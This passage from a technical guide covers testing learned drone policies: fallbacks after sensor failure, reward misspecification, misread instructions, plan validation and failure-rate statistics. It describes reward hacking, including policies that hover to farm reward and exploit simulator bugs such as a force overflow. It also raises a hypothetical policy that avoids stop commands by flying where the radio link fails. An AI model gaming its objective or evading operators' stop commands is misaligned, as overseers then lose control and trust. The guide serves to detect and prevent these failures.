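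The formula also tends to produce false danger, because it lowers the estimated reward. For example, it might make another aircraft appear closer than it is. False reassurance, such as a nearby aircraft appearing farther away, could be more dangerous and needs separate training and testing. The MK30's false landing was a case of false reassurance, since it made cutting the power look safe.

Zongo and colleagues also proved a limit on how much expected reward false observations can cost:

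$$\text{loss}\leq\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$$

*Q*max is the largest possible size of the expected reward, and *B* measures how much false observations change the policy's decisions. With the discount factor γ at 0.99 and *R* at 0.35, the fraction is about 35. The bound is therefore below *Q*max only if *B* is less than about 0.0004, meaning that false observations hardly change the policy's decisions. The bound concerns average reward, so it doesn't guarantee separation on any particular flight.

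Filters that act during flight could complement or replace such training. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studies this approach, which a later section covers.

### Holding, landing or returning

Once the aircraft detects a sensor failure, it needs a fallback that doesn't use the failed sensor. The forest quadrotor's options depend on what still works.

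| Failed sensor | Hold position | Land nearby | Return to the pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Possible if the lidar can track nearby trunks | Possible where the lidar shows clear ground | Needs another source of position, such as a lidar map |
| Lidar | Risky among trees, since GPS errors can exceed the 0.25 m margin | Only over a spot that the lidar recently showed was clear | Only after a climb through space known to be clear |
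| Inertial unit | Needs a spare unit to keep the aircraft stable | Needs a spare unit | Needs a spare unit |

If an aircraft returns on its inertial unit alone, its position estimate soon becomes inaccurate. Software computes the estimate by integrating acceleration twice, so a constant acceleration error *b* produces a position error of ½*bt*². An error of 0.05 m/s², roughly what a tilt error of 0.3° would cause, puts the estimate 2.5 m off after 10 seconds and 90 m after a minute.

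Holding position is impossible until the aircraft has stopped. The distance it needs is

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the time taken to detect the fault and *a* is its braking rate. With a detection time of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², the quadrotor needs 30 m to stop from 15 m/s, but only 5 m from 5 m/s. If its lidar can see only 10 m between the trees, it must already be flying slowly when the lidar fails. A better fallback program can't make up for excess speed.

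Landing at once shortens a damaged aircraft's time in the air, but the aircraft may come down on a path or in a garden. Returning takes it to a prepared site but exposes everyone along the route to a second failure. A sensible order for the forest quadrotor is to slow down, hold position if it can do so reliably, and then choose between landing at a known clear spot and returning to the pad. It can't hold for long on a low battery, so the fallback also needs a time limit.

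Amazon calls the MK30's fallback a safe contingent landing. According to FLYING, the aircraft switches from forward to vertical flight and uses its perception system to look for a clear place to land. It made such a landing in Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, after clipping an internet cable, and nobody was hurt. The fallback would be much less dependable if the fault were in the perception system.

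Fallbacks need their own tests. Amazon deliberately stops motors and disables the primary flight computer at different points in a mission to check that the aircraft can still return. Teams can disable each sensor in the same way, in forward flight, over the delivery point and just before landing. These tests carry risk. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a trial of the MK30's contingent landing on 21 February 2025. Staff had placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the hovering aircraft. The flight ended in a collision that substantially damaged the MK30.

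## Checking for misstated goals and misread instructions

An aircraft with accurate sensors and working motors can still perform the wrong task. Its designers may have rewarded the wrong behaviour during training, or the aircraft may misread a correct instruction in flight and deliver to the wrong gate. A policy can also learn an unintended goal if that goal and the intended one called for the same behaviour throughout training.

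A single failed delivery can look the same in all three cases, because the package isn't where it should be. Engineers need other evidence to tell the cases apart.

| Failure | During training | In flight | Test that identifies it | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified reward | Reward is high, but the policy already fails at the real task | The same failure | Compare the reward with true task results | Change the reward |
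| Different goal learned | Reward and task results are both good | Policy fails where the learned goal and the intended one part | Separate the two goals on purpose | Train on cases in which they differ |
| Misread instruction | Policy flies well to the goals it receives | Policy flies well to a place that nobody requested | Compare the goal in the flight log with the request | Clarify and confirm before acting |

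The agent that Ellis and colleagues describe went to green cells instead of the goal because it had learned a different goal. The forest quadrotor could also learn a different goal if every simulated target lay on a pale landing pad. It might then fly to a sunlit rock, even though its reward was correct and the sender's instruction was clear.

### Rewards that pay for the wrong behaviour

Reward misspecification means that a policy can raise its training reward through behaviour its designers did not want. The mistake can be hard to see in the reward formula.

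Suppose the quadrotor's designers want to help it find the target. They give it a reward of 1 for every step it spends near the target and 50 for delivering the package, which ends the episode (one simulated flight). The discount factor is 0.99. An aircraft that is already at the target earns 50 if it delivers at once. If it hovers there forever, it earns

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.99^t=\frac{1}{1-0.99}=100$$

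The designers may have expected the aircraft to hover briefly and then deliver. But if it hovers for *n* steps first, its return is

$$100(1-0.99^n)+50\times0.99^n=100-50\times0.99^n$$

The return increases with every extra step of hovering, so the best policy never delivers. At 50 steps a second, five seconds of hovering raises the return from 50 to about 96.

A limited battery only partly solves the problem. If the policy can observe how much time is left, its best plan is to hover until the last possible step and deliver then. If it can't, hovering to the end still beats immediate delivery in any episode with at least 69 steps (about 1.4 seconds) left.

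The designers could raise the delivery reward to 200, which is more than hovering can earn at the current discount factor. But if someone later raises that factor to 0.999 so that the policy plans further ahead, hovering becomes worth 1,000 and the aircraft stops delivering again.

Copying a reward from another task carries the same risk. The reward that Saj and colleagues used adds 4 for every step in the air, so an aircraft that never lands can collect up to 400. That suits a policy trained to hover, but a delivery policy would need a final reward above 400 to make finishing worthwhile.

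Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, divide such mistakes into three types. Each could affect the forest quadrotor:

- **Misweighting:** the reward covers the right things but gives them the wrong importance. The penalty for passing within 0.25 m of a tree might be so small that saving two seconds outweighs it.
- **Wrong measure** (they call it ontological): the reward uses a poor stand-in for what the designers want. It might score the aircraft's position when it releases the package, although the package can bounce or roll.
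- **Wrong scope:** the reward measures the right thing in too few places or for too short a time. It might count obstacle clearance between the trees but ignore the area around the take-off pad.

Pan and colleagues built nine misspecified rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained policies on these rewards and scored the policies on the true objective. In five of the nine cases, the true score fell as the policies became more capable, and in four of those, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size.

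One of the abrupt changes happened at a motorway junction. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge from the slip road, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, so its passengers could not continue their journey. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the main road no longer had to brake.

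A reward that worked with a small network therefore needs another check when engineers enlarge the network. Pan and colleagues also saw the true score fall when they gave policies finer control or better observations, which a drone team would normally consider improvements. However, four of the nine flawed rewards caused no such drop, so a flawed formula is a reason to test a policy but doesn't prove that it will misbehave.

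### Guiding a policy without changing its goal

Deleting the reward for being near the target would remove the reason to hover. But the policy would then receive no reward until it delivered a package by chance, which might take a very long time. Designers often add small rewards for progress to speed up learning, a technique called reward shaping.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to do this without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds this reward to each step:

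$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here *s* is the state before the step and *s′* the state after it. Over a flight of *T* steps, almost all of these additions cancel out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero once the episode has ended, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term depends only on where the flight started, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

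For the quadrotor, the potential could be 20 minus the distance to the target in metres, or zero beyond 20 m. The reward for delivery is still 50, and hovering by itself no longer earns any reward.

| Step | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Fly from 10 m to 9.7 m from the target | 0.99 × 10.3 − 10 ≈ +0.2 |
| Fly back from 9.7 m to 10 m | 0.99 × 10 − 10.3 = −0.4 |
| Hover over the target | 0.99 × 20 − 20 = −0.2 |
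| Deliver and end the episode | 0 − 20 = −20 |

The aircraft now gets an immediate reward for approaching the target but can't gain reward by flying back and forth. Once it is over the target, delivery earns 50 − 20 = 30, while hovering forever loses a total of 20. The difference is 50, the same as if the designers rewarded delivery without shaping.

Setting the final potential to zero is essential. Suppose a programmer leaves it at 20 when the aircraft crashes right beside the target. The penalty for crashing is then only 0.2, while the penalty for hovering is 20, so a policy that hasn't yet learned to deliver would do better by crashing.

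Ng and colleagues traced some well-known faults in reward shaping to bonuses that did not have this form, and gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also includes the converse result that any other change, apart from rescaling the reward, may make a worse policy score best unless the designers know more about the task.

The guarantee applies to the best possible policy, which a training run of limited length may not find. Shaping also preserves any mistakes in the original reward. If the delivery reward ignores a person standing under the aircraft, shaping won't make the policy wait for that person to move.

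### Exploiting the simulator

Sometimes the reward formula is reasonable, but the simulator calculates the reward from inaccurate physics. Training can produce a policy that exploits these errors because they offer an easy way to score well.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 accounts of surprising results from evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy and vary the best-scoring candidates. In one, Robert Feldt used such an algorithm in 1997 to develop a controller for braking aircraft as they landed. Candidates scored well if they put little force on the aircraft. The algorithm produced controllers that applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number overflowed and wrapped round to zero. The simulator then recorded a perfectly gentle landing, although such a force would have been disastrous for a real aircraft.

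Pan and colleagues found something similar in the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane along a river. They rewarded policies for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Like the hovering quadrotor, some policies earned a high reward by staying in place. They exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of a level while the game kept running.

Neither case involved a real aircraft. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add 26 accounts from other areas of machine learning and argue that newer models, trained on vast amounts of internet data, still exploit their objectives and can do so more effectively. Both collections consist of selected anecdotes. They can justify adding a row to the quadrotor's worksheet, but they can't support an occurrence score because they don't show how often the failure occurs.

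The row could describe a less dramatic error, in which the simulator misses some collisions. If a simulator checks for collisions 50 times a second, an aircraft flying at 15 m/s moves 0.3 m between checks. A 10 cm long aircraft could pass through a 2 cm branch without the simulator recording a hit. After enough training, the policy might treat thin branches as open air.

A widely repeated story about a military drone should not go into the worksheet as evidence. In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that had learned in simulation to attack missile sites. According to Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied*, he said the operator sometimes refused permission, but the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator.

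The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published a correction on 2 June 2023, quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. According to the correction, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke", and the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He also said that the Air Force had never run it.

The thought experiment does suggest that design reviewers could usefully ask whether a stop command reduces the policy's reward and whether the policy can avoid receiving one. For example, if an operator in the simulator ends some flights early, a policy that earns reward at every step would collect more by staying behind a hill where the radio link fails.

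### How drones misread instructions

A drone that accepts spoken or written requests has to work out which place the request refers to. Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can do this. In some designs, the model or a network built on it also produces the motion commands. In others, it only selects a goal, and a conventional planner flies the aircraft there.

The words of an instruction often fit several places. *LookasideVLN* (Ning, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that "go to the kitchen" identifies one room in most houses, while a city contains many objects that match "tree", "wall" or "traffic light". Directions such as "turn right" help narrow the choice, but their meaning depends on which way the aircraft is facing when it reaches the previous landmark. If it has gone to the wrong junction, it may turn right as instructed and still end up on the wrong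 street.

#### Short commands with several stages

In *HUGE-Bench*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested policies on short commands that imply a series of actions. For instance, to "inspect the building on the left", a drone has to identify the building, approach it, descend, circle it at a safe distance, and return to its starting position. The researchers surveyed four real sites from the air, reconstructed them in a simulator, and generated flights for eight tasks. They used 5,330 flights for training and 887 for testing, and 294 of the test flights involved unfamiliar landmarks or wording.

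The policy with the best coverage, π0.5, passed within a set distance of 58% of the points on the intended paths. A related policy, π0, made the most progress through the stages, completing 65% on average. Its failures took three main forms:

- It chose the wrong target and flew a perfectly reasonable path around it.
- It lost track of its progress, so it stopped early, missed part of the area or repeated what it had already done.
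- It hit an obstacle while flying in roughly the right direction.

Guo and colleagues illustrate these failures with example flights rather than counting them, so the study doesn't show which is most common. They do report collision rates for crossing an area with obstacles. π0 collided in 1.1% of flights, π0.5 in 1.8% and a third policy, FastVLM, in 6.0%. OpenVLA had the lowest rate, 0.3%, but completed very little of any task. Guo and colleagues warn against comparing its rate with the others, because a drone that spins in place rarely collides with anything.

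With step-by-step instructions, π0.5 covered 70% of the intended path instead of 58%, and its collision rate halved to 0.9%. FastVLM also covered more of the path, but its collision rate rose from 6.0% to 9.6%, perhaps because it flew further into the obstacles. A delivery company could reduce misreadings by having an operator or a form break requests into steps, but it would still need to check for collisions separately. Moving people and vehicles, which were absent from the simulated sites, would make the task harder.

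#### Real flights to described objects

*Fly0* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a narrower role. Every one or two seconds, the model marks the requested object in a camera image and picks a spatial relation, such as "front" or "left". Other software uses depth readings to convert these into a point in space, and keeps that point as the goal even if a branch hides the object. A lidar-based planner then flies the aircraft there, updating the path 50 times a second.

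Xu and colleagues tested the system in 800 real flights, giving it each of 160 instructions five times, at 18 locations on campuses and in parks. A flight succeeded if it ended within 5 m of the correct point without a collision or a safety intervention. The system succeeded in 62.9% of flights, compared with 41.5% for the next-best method. Xu and colleagues classified the failures by their main cause.

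| Main cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous object | 24% | Several similar trees or poles |
| Wrong spatial relation | 19% | Misreading "front of the building" |
| Depth error | 17% | A thin pole or a glass wall |
| Drift in the position estimate | 12% | A long flight along a corridor |
| Planner gets stuck | 10% | Dense shrubs near a path |
| Network delay | 9% | A weak signal to the computer running the model |
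| Moving obstacle | 9% | A pedestrian or bicycle |

The first two causes, both misreadings of the instruction, account for 43% of the failures. If these shares apply to all the unsuccessful flights, the system misread the instruction in about 16% of flights. The success rate was 71.9% when the instruction simply named an object, but 49.5% when the scene contained several objects that looked alike.

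A few of these misreadings may come from rules that people wrote. The system defines "front" as the side of the object that faces the aircraft when the model identifies it. This works for a tree, but a drone approaching a house from the garden would treat the back of the house as its front. A better vision-language model would not correct that mistake, because the system applies the rule after the model has identified the object.

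The success rates also allow too much error for the forest quadrotor, which has to leave its package within 0.5 m of the target. For instructions with nested relations, such as a tree behind one object and to the left of another, the system came within 5 m in 47.6% of flights and within 2 m in 34.2%.

#### Reaching the area but missing the target

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Is Not Finding*, examined where failed flights ended. They used CityNav, a simulated benchmark based on scans of Birmingham and Cambridge, in which a drone looks for an object from a description such as a white car on a named street. The drone succeeds if it stops within 20 m of the object. They tested five trained navigators and a simple rule that sends the drone to the middle of the landmarks named in the description, without looking for the object.

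Of these six, the simple rule and two trained navigators, HETT and FlightGPT, usually reached the right area. In 56–79% of their failures, the target was inside the 100 m square below the drone when it stopped. In 21.5% of all its flights, HETT flew within 20 m of the target but then stopped too far away.

To find out why, Li and colleagues changed the target in 386 instructions and left the landmarks alone. For example, they replaced "building" with "parking lot" where a parking lot lay beside the same landmarks. The new object was typically about 40 m from the original target. HETT's stopping point moved by a median of 4 m. FlightGPT's moved by 18 m, but not towards the new object. FlightGPT stopped within 20 m of that object in 15.8% of flights with the original instruction and 15.3% with the new one.

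The navigators had largely learned to go to the landmarks. This resembles the case of the green cells, because going to the landmarks often produced the right result in training. The simple rule succeeded in 40.2% of flights, more than any of the trained navigators. The training signals also contributed. Li and colleagues note that all of them rewarded the drone for getting close and none rewarded it for identifying the described object. An analyst should record both causes, because better examples would address the first and a better reward would address the second.

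Li and colleagues added a final step that draws the landmarks' outlines on the drone's camera view and asks a separately trained vision-language model to find the target. This raised HETT's success rate from 25.9% to 54.6% and FlightGPT's from 24.2% to 48.9%. It also made the drone respond to a changed target. When the instruction was changed to name a new object, 30.6% of HETT's flights with this step ended within 20 m of that object, compared with 10.1% under the original instruction.

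The fix makes the drone depend on the map. When the researchers shifted every outline by 40 m, HETT's success rate fell from 51.3% to 34.2%, below the 43.5% of a similar model that used no outlines. These figures exclude a second look from higher up. The worksheet for a drone using this method would need another row for misplaced landmarks, listing an outdated map or a GPS error as the cause.

### Logging task results separately from reward

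The easiest check happens during training. Engineers write a separate program that measures whether the policy did the job, and they never use its results as a reward. For the forest quadrotor, it would record whether the package landed within 0.5 m of the target, how close the aircraft came to any obstacle, its top speed, and whether it completed the flight.

The team then compares the two records for every saved version of the policy. In the hovering example, the average reward would climb towards 100 while the number of deliveries fell to zero, so anyone who looked only at the reward would think training was going well.

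This comparison has to continue throughout training. In one of their Atari tests, Pan and colleagues underweighted smooth flying in the reward. The true score rose with the reward at first but fell with further training, so a single early check of the policy would have missed the decline.

It also helps to record separately whether the aircraft reached the area, identified the target, released the package and returned. A single success rate would not distinguish a navigator that never gets close from one that flies past the target.

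The task record can contain the same errors as the simulator. If the program had read the overflowing force in Feldt's simulator, it too would have reported a gentle landing. Where possible, the program should use a different calculation, such as working out the force from the aircraft's mass and change in speed. Engineers should also watch recordings of the highest-scoring flights, because flights that use an exploit are likely to be among them.

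### Testing ambiguous and conflicting instructions

Before the aircraft enters service, the team should write instructions for which it knows the correct response, including some the aircraft should not carry out.

| Instruction or change | Correct response |
|---|---|
| "Leave it by the green gate", with one green gate | Go to the gate |
| Same instruction, with two green gates | Ask which one |
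| "Leave it at the front door, behind the house" | Ask, because the two parts may conflict |
| Replace "gate" with "shed" and keep the other landmarks | Go to the shed |
| Use different words for the same place | Go to the same place as before |
| Spoken address differs from the address on the order | Stay on the ground until someone resolves it |

The test that changes only the target is particularly useful because it can expose a policy that ignores part of the instruction. The team should measure both how close the aircraft gets to the new target and how far its stopping point moves. If Li and colleagues had measured only movement, they could have mistaken FlightGPT's 18 m shift for a response to the new instruction.

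Writing enough test instructions by hand takes time. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated the work for agents that navigate indoors. Its tool, CanTest, uses a language model to write instructions, then repeatedly alters the ones most likely to cause failures. It makes small changes to stay close to a known failure and large ones to look for new failures. CanTest found 23–34% more failures than the best alternative.

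CanTest also tries to identify what went wrong first by comparing the agent's perception, memory, planning and choice of action with the expected output at each step. One early mistake can cause several later ones. If a drone mistakes one gate for another, its memory and route will also be wrong, and improving its route planner won't help. When Chen and colleagues used the expected outputs to repair failed runs, they succeeded in 81–97% of cases, which suggests that the diagnoses were mostly sound. The method needs a simulator that can supply the right answer for each step, and the same figures may not apply to drones outdoors.

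### Asking for clarification

If an instruction could refer to two places, the safest response is usually a question. Asking has a cost, though, because it delays the flight and people may stop reading the questions if there are too many. A simple rule is to ask when

$$p\,C_{\text{wrong}}>C_{\text{ask}}$$

where *p* is the probability that the aircraft has chosen the wrong target and the two *C* terms are the costs of a wrong delivery and of a question. If a wrong delivery costs 50 times as much as a question, the aircraft should ask whenever *p* exceeds 2%.

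Estimating *p* is the hard part. Li and colleagues tested an object detector that uses the target's description to search for it. They measured how well the detector's confidence score distinguished views that contained the target from views that did not. The result was 0.52, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, so a drone that used the confidence score to decide when to ask would ask almost at random.

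Counting the possible targets may work better. Fly0's software flags an instruction as ambiguous if it finds two candidates for the same phrase more than 1.5 m apart. Two green gates that far apart would trigger a question even if the model was confident about one of them. This rule fails if only one of the gates is in view, so the software should also search a map or earlier images of the site.

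The best time to ask about an unclear instruction is before take-off, when waiting uses no battery. The question should offer a choice, such as "the gate by the red car or the gate by the bins?", preferably with pictures, because it is too easy to answer yes to "Is this the right gate?" without looking. If the question comes up only after the aircraft arrives, it needs a time limit, after which the aircraft returns with the package.

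### Confirming the target

A clear instruction can still lead to the wrong object, so the aircraft needs another check before it releases the package. Xu and colleagues list a clarification prompt among the remedies for ambiguous objects, and they also measured the effect of two automatic checks. One holds back a doubtful new goal if it is more than 3 m from the previous one. The other requires successive observations to agree, or a view from a second position, before the software accepts the new goal.

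Without these checks, the aircraft pursued a wrong goal for more than three seconds in 18% of flights. The distance check reduced this to 11%, and adding the second view reduced it to 7%. The share of successful flights rose from 58.1% to 62.9%.

These checks mainly catch a goal that jumps around. In one real flight, the instruction described a tree behind a sign and to the left of a lamp post, but the model consistently chose a similar tree nearby. The software accepted this tree because the depth readings were good and two further views agreed on its position, but those views did not confirm that it was the right tree. The aircraft flew safely to the wrong place.

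Confirmation therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the same model reading the same description. The aircraft could compare its position with the address on the order, look for a printed code on a delivery mat, or send the recipient a live picture and wait for approval. GPS errors can be larger than the gap between two front doors, and a mat works only where someone has put one out. A live picture is more flexible, but the recipient has to be available to look at it.

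### Validating the plan

Language models can also write the whole flight plan. In *PEACE*, Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026) built a system that gives a language model a request, the aircraft's state and a list of detected objects. The model returns a complete plan made up of commands from a fixed set, such as "take off to 5 m" and "move forward 3 m". Another program carries out the commands in order and calls the model again only if one fails.

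A separate validator checks each movement command before it reaches the autopilot. It has two rules. If the requested height is outside the permitted range, the validator changes it to the nearest permitted height. If the destination lies outside a boundary around the take-off point, the validator rejects the command and reports the reason to the planner, which gets a limited number of chances to produce a new plan. Because the rules are simple geometry, engineers can check them without having to understand the language model. (Limits on the faster commands beneath the plan, such as thrust and rotation rates, need separate protection.)

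Suppose a sender asks the forest quadrotor to deliver to a clearing 520 m away, and the boundary is at 500 m. The validator correctly rejects the final leg. Every other plan that reaches the clearing also crosses the boundary, so the planner runs out of attempts and the mission fails with the package still on board.

Uysal and colleagues observed this pattern when they simulated 108 requests, eight of which called for unsafe actions. They describe the rejections as working by design but leading to mission failure. The tests were preliminary and did not measure success rates, so they show how the mechanism behaves but not how often it would save or end a flight. A team should log prevented breaches and failed missions separately, because counting every rejection as a success could lead it to overlook a planner that regularly proposes impossible deliveries.

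A rejection in mid-flight may also leave the aircraft above the trees with no valid next command. Checking the whole plan before take-off avoids some of these cases. For the others, the aircraft needs a fallback that it can carry out without a new plan from the model.

Changing a command can be riskier than rejecting it. For example, a plan might be to climb to 60 m and fly 200 m forward over a ridge where the treetops reach 45 m. If the height limit is 40 m, the validator lowers the climb to 40 m and then approves the forward leg, which is within both limits. The aircraft then flies into trees that the original plan would have cleared, unless another function prevents it. After any change, the software should recheck all the remaining steps together, including their clearance from obstacles.

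The plan can also become outdated without breaking a rule. Suppose the instruction is to deliver a package beside a parked van, and the van drives away after the model writes the plan. The aircraft may complete every command and leave the package in an empty space. PEACE would not call the model again, because no command failed.

Limits on height and distance do not test whether the plan matches the request, since a delivery to the wrong gate can satisfy both limits. For the forest quadrotor, the validator should also compare the planned target with the request, check that the battery can cover the return flight, and require a recorded confirmation of the target before it permits the release command.

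## Testing for policy failures and estimating their rates

A policy that receives accurate readings and the right target can still compute a bad command. Engineers look for such failures mainly by experiment, to learn in which conditions the policy fails and how often it will fail in service. Tests that are good at finding failures can give a badly misleading estimate of how common those failures are.

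### Kinds of policy failure

| Failure | What the flight log shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing command | Course and speed stay the same as the obstacle gets closer | Aircraft flies straight into a thin trunk |
| Late command | The right manoeuvre starts after the last point at which it could work | Aircraft is still moving sideways when it reaches the trunk |
| Weak command | The turn starts in time but is too small | Aircraft clips the edge of a branch |
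| Strong command | The turn is much larger than the gap requires | Aircraft swings round one tree into the next |
| Oscillating commands | Commands keep reversing direction, sometimes with growing force | Aircraft weaves between two trunks and loses height |

Different failures can end in the same crash. Suppose the forest quadrotor, flying at 15 m/s, has to move 1 m sideways to pass a trunk with its full 0.25 m margin, and can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s². The move takes √(2 × 1 / 5) ≈ 0.63 s, so it has to start at least 9.5 m before the trunk. If the policy starts it at 8 m, the aircraft moves only 0.71 m and clips the trunk. If the policy starts on time but accelerates at 3.5 m/s², the aircraft moves 0.70 m and clips the trunk in almost the same place. Investigators can tell whether the command was late or weak only from the log. The remedies may differ, since a late command might come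 from training with simulated motors that respond too quickly, and a weak one from a reward that penalises large commands.

Before recording a crash as a policy failure, the team should rule out other causes. If an aircraft hits a tree, for example, the team can repeat the flight in a simulator from the same starting state and give the policy the true positions and distances instead of the estimated ones. If the aircraft now avoids the tree, the sensors or the estimator caused the crash. The team should also check that some sequence of commands would have prevented the crash, because no policy can steer an aircraft flying at 15 m/s around a trunk that first appears 2 m ahead.

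Testers also need a definition of failure that a program can apply. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) counts a simulated quadrotor flight as a crash if the aircraft touches the ground, tilts more than 60° or strays more than 1 m from its intended position. A pass 0.1 m from a trunk would not count as a crash under this definition. For the forest quadrotor, the program should also record every breach of the 0.25 m margin and every flight that doesn't finish.

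### Testing one phase at a time

In RL-STPA, Senczyszyn and colleagues train the policy on the whole mission but test it one phase at a time. They used recordings of successful flights to identify three phases: take-off and flight to a point, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. Testing the phases separately gives each one enough runs, because a policy that often crashes among the trees would rarely reach the landing in a full-mission test. The starting states should come from recorded missions, because the aircraft may enter the trees faster or more steeply tilted than in an idealized starting state.

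For each phase, the team writes down the unsafe control actions and then chooses disturbances that might provoke them. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose these ranges:

| Part of the loop | Disturbance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Random noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.5 |
| Sensors | Blocked field of view | 0 to 50% |
| Sensors | Delay | 0 to 5 frames |
| Motors | Slow response | 0 to 5 time steps |
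| Motors | Random noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.5 |
| Surroundings | Wind | 0 to 40 mph (18 m/s) |
| Surroundings | Fog density | 0 to 1 |

They also list moving obstacles. No one can judge abstract ranges until they are translated into flight conditions. At 50 frames a second, for example, a five-frame delay lasts 0.1 s, during which the quadrotor can fly 1.5 m, six times its obstacle margin.

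The range of test conditions should extend past those the team expects in service, since a test in which nothing fails doesn't locate the limit. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) describes a program that raises gust strength or payload step by step to find where a controller breaks down. In its payload test, a controller that doesn't adapt to the load performed much worse as the load grew, while two adaptive controllers kept high success rates.

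After the runs, testers sort the failures by kind and compare the conditions of failed and successful flights. If most late turns occur in a tailwind, they can rerun those flights with only the wind direction changed, because other conditions may have varied with the wind in the original tests.

Testing every combination of disturbance levels soon becomes impractical. Seven disturbances at five levels each give 78,125 combinations, and running each one 20 times would take more than 1.5 million simulated flights.

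### The forest quadrotor's results

Senczyszyn and colleagues trained the policy for 20 million time steps with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. They report results only for the obstacle-avoidance phase. Each run began at a fixed distance from an obstacle, and the aircraft had to reach a target the same distance beyond it. The intervals below are not in their paper.

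| Condition | Successful runs | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree, still air | 20 of 20 | 83–100% |
| One tree, 2.25 m/s wind | 20 of 20 | 83–100% |
| One tree, 4.5 m/s wind | 19 of 20 | 75–99.9% |
| One tree, 9 m/s wind | 11 of 20 | 32–77% |
| One tree, 18 m/s wind | 8 of 20 | 19–64% |
| Three trees, still air | 18 of 20 | 68–99% |

In the 9 m/s wind, the main problem was that the avoidance command was sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong. With three trees, it was too weak.

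Each interval contains the success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The lower limit for 20 successes in 20 runs is 83%, because a policy with that true success rate would succeed in all 20 runs in about 2.5% of such tests (0.83²⁰ ≈ 0.025). A perfect score in 20 runs therefore doesn't rule out a true failure rate of one flight in six.

The results support the claim that a 9 m/s wind makes this policy worse. If the wind had no effect, a gap as large as 20 versus 11 successes would occur by chance in about one of every 800 comparisons. The results don't establish that three trees are harder than one, because a gap like 20 versus 18 would occur by chance in about half of all comparisons. For the same reason, they don't establish a difference between the two strongest winds.

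The strongest wind may also be a poor test of the policy. If the 15 m/s speed limit refers to airspeed, the aircraft can't make headway against an 18 m/s wind whatever commands it receives.

More seriously, the researchers counted some runs as successful in which the aircraft broke the 0.25 m separation limit, even with one tree and no wind. The success rate was therefore 100% despite a hazard that the test was meant to detect. A better report would give the distribution of closest distances across runs, or at least the share of runs that broke the limit.

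Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the policy is safe to deploy around obstacles of constant size in winds of up to 4.5 m/s. Their results are too weak to support this conclusion. The limit was already broken in still air, the interval at 4.5 m/s allows for a failure in one flight out of four, and the paper gives no results for take-off or landing, or for the policy after they changed its reward and training. The tests are more convincing as a demonstration of the method, which exposed a weakness in wind that a test in still air would have missed.

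### How many runs a low failure rate requires

If a policy fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the number of failure-free runs needed to support a claim that the rate is below *p*, with 95% confidence:

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

By the rule of three, a team needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a policy's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one run fails, the team needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim. If the team changes the policy after the failure, it has to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

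The runs also have to be independent. Suppose a team flies 100 runs in each of 30 simulated forests, and whether the policy fails depends mainly on how the trees are arranged. The evidence is then closer to that from 30 independent runs than from 3,000, and supports a failure rate below about 10% instead of 0.1%.

Very low target failure rates are impractical to verify this way. The swarm design by Giacomossi and colleagues allows one uncontrolled crash in ten million flight hours. Supporting that figure directly would take 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years of continuous flight. A thousand simulators running at ten times real speed could do it in about four months, provided that the policy stayed unchanged and the simulator was accurate enough to give a meaningful result.

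Measuring a rate takes more runs than showing that it lies below a limit. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a legged robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. At that rate, a tester needs on average about 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100. For rare failures, the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so it is about 10% after 100 failures.

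### Searching for failures

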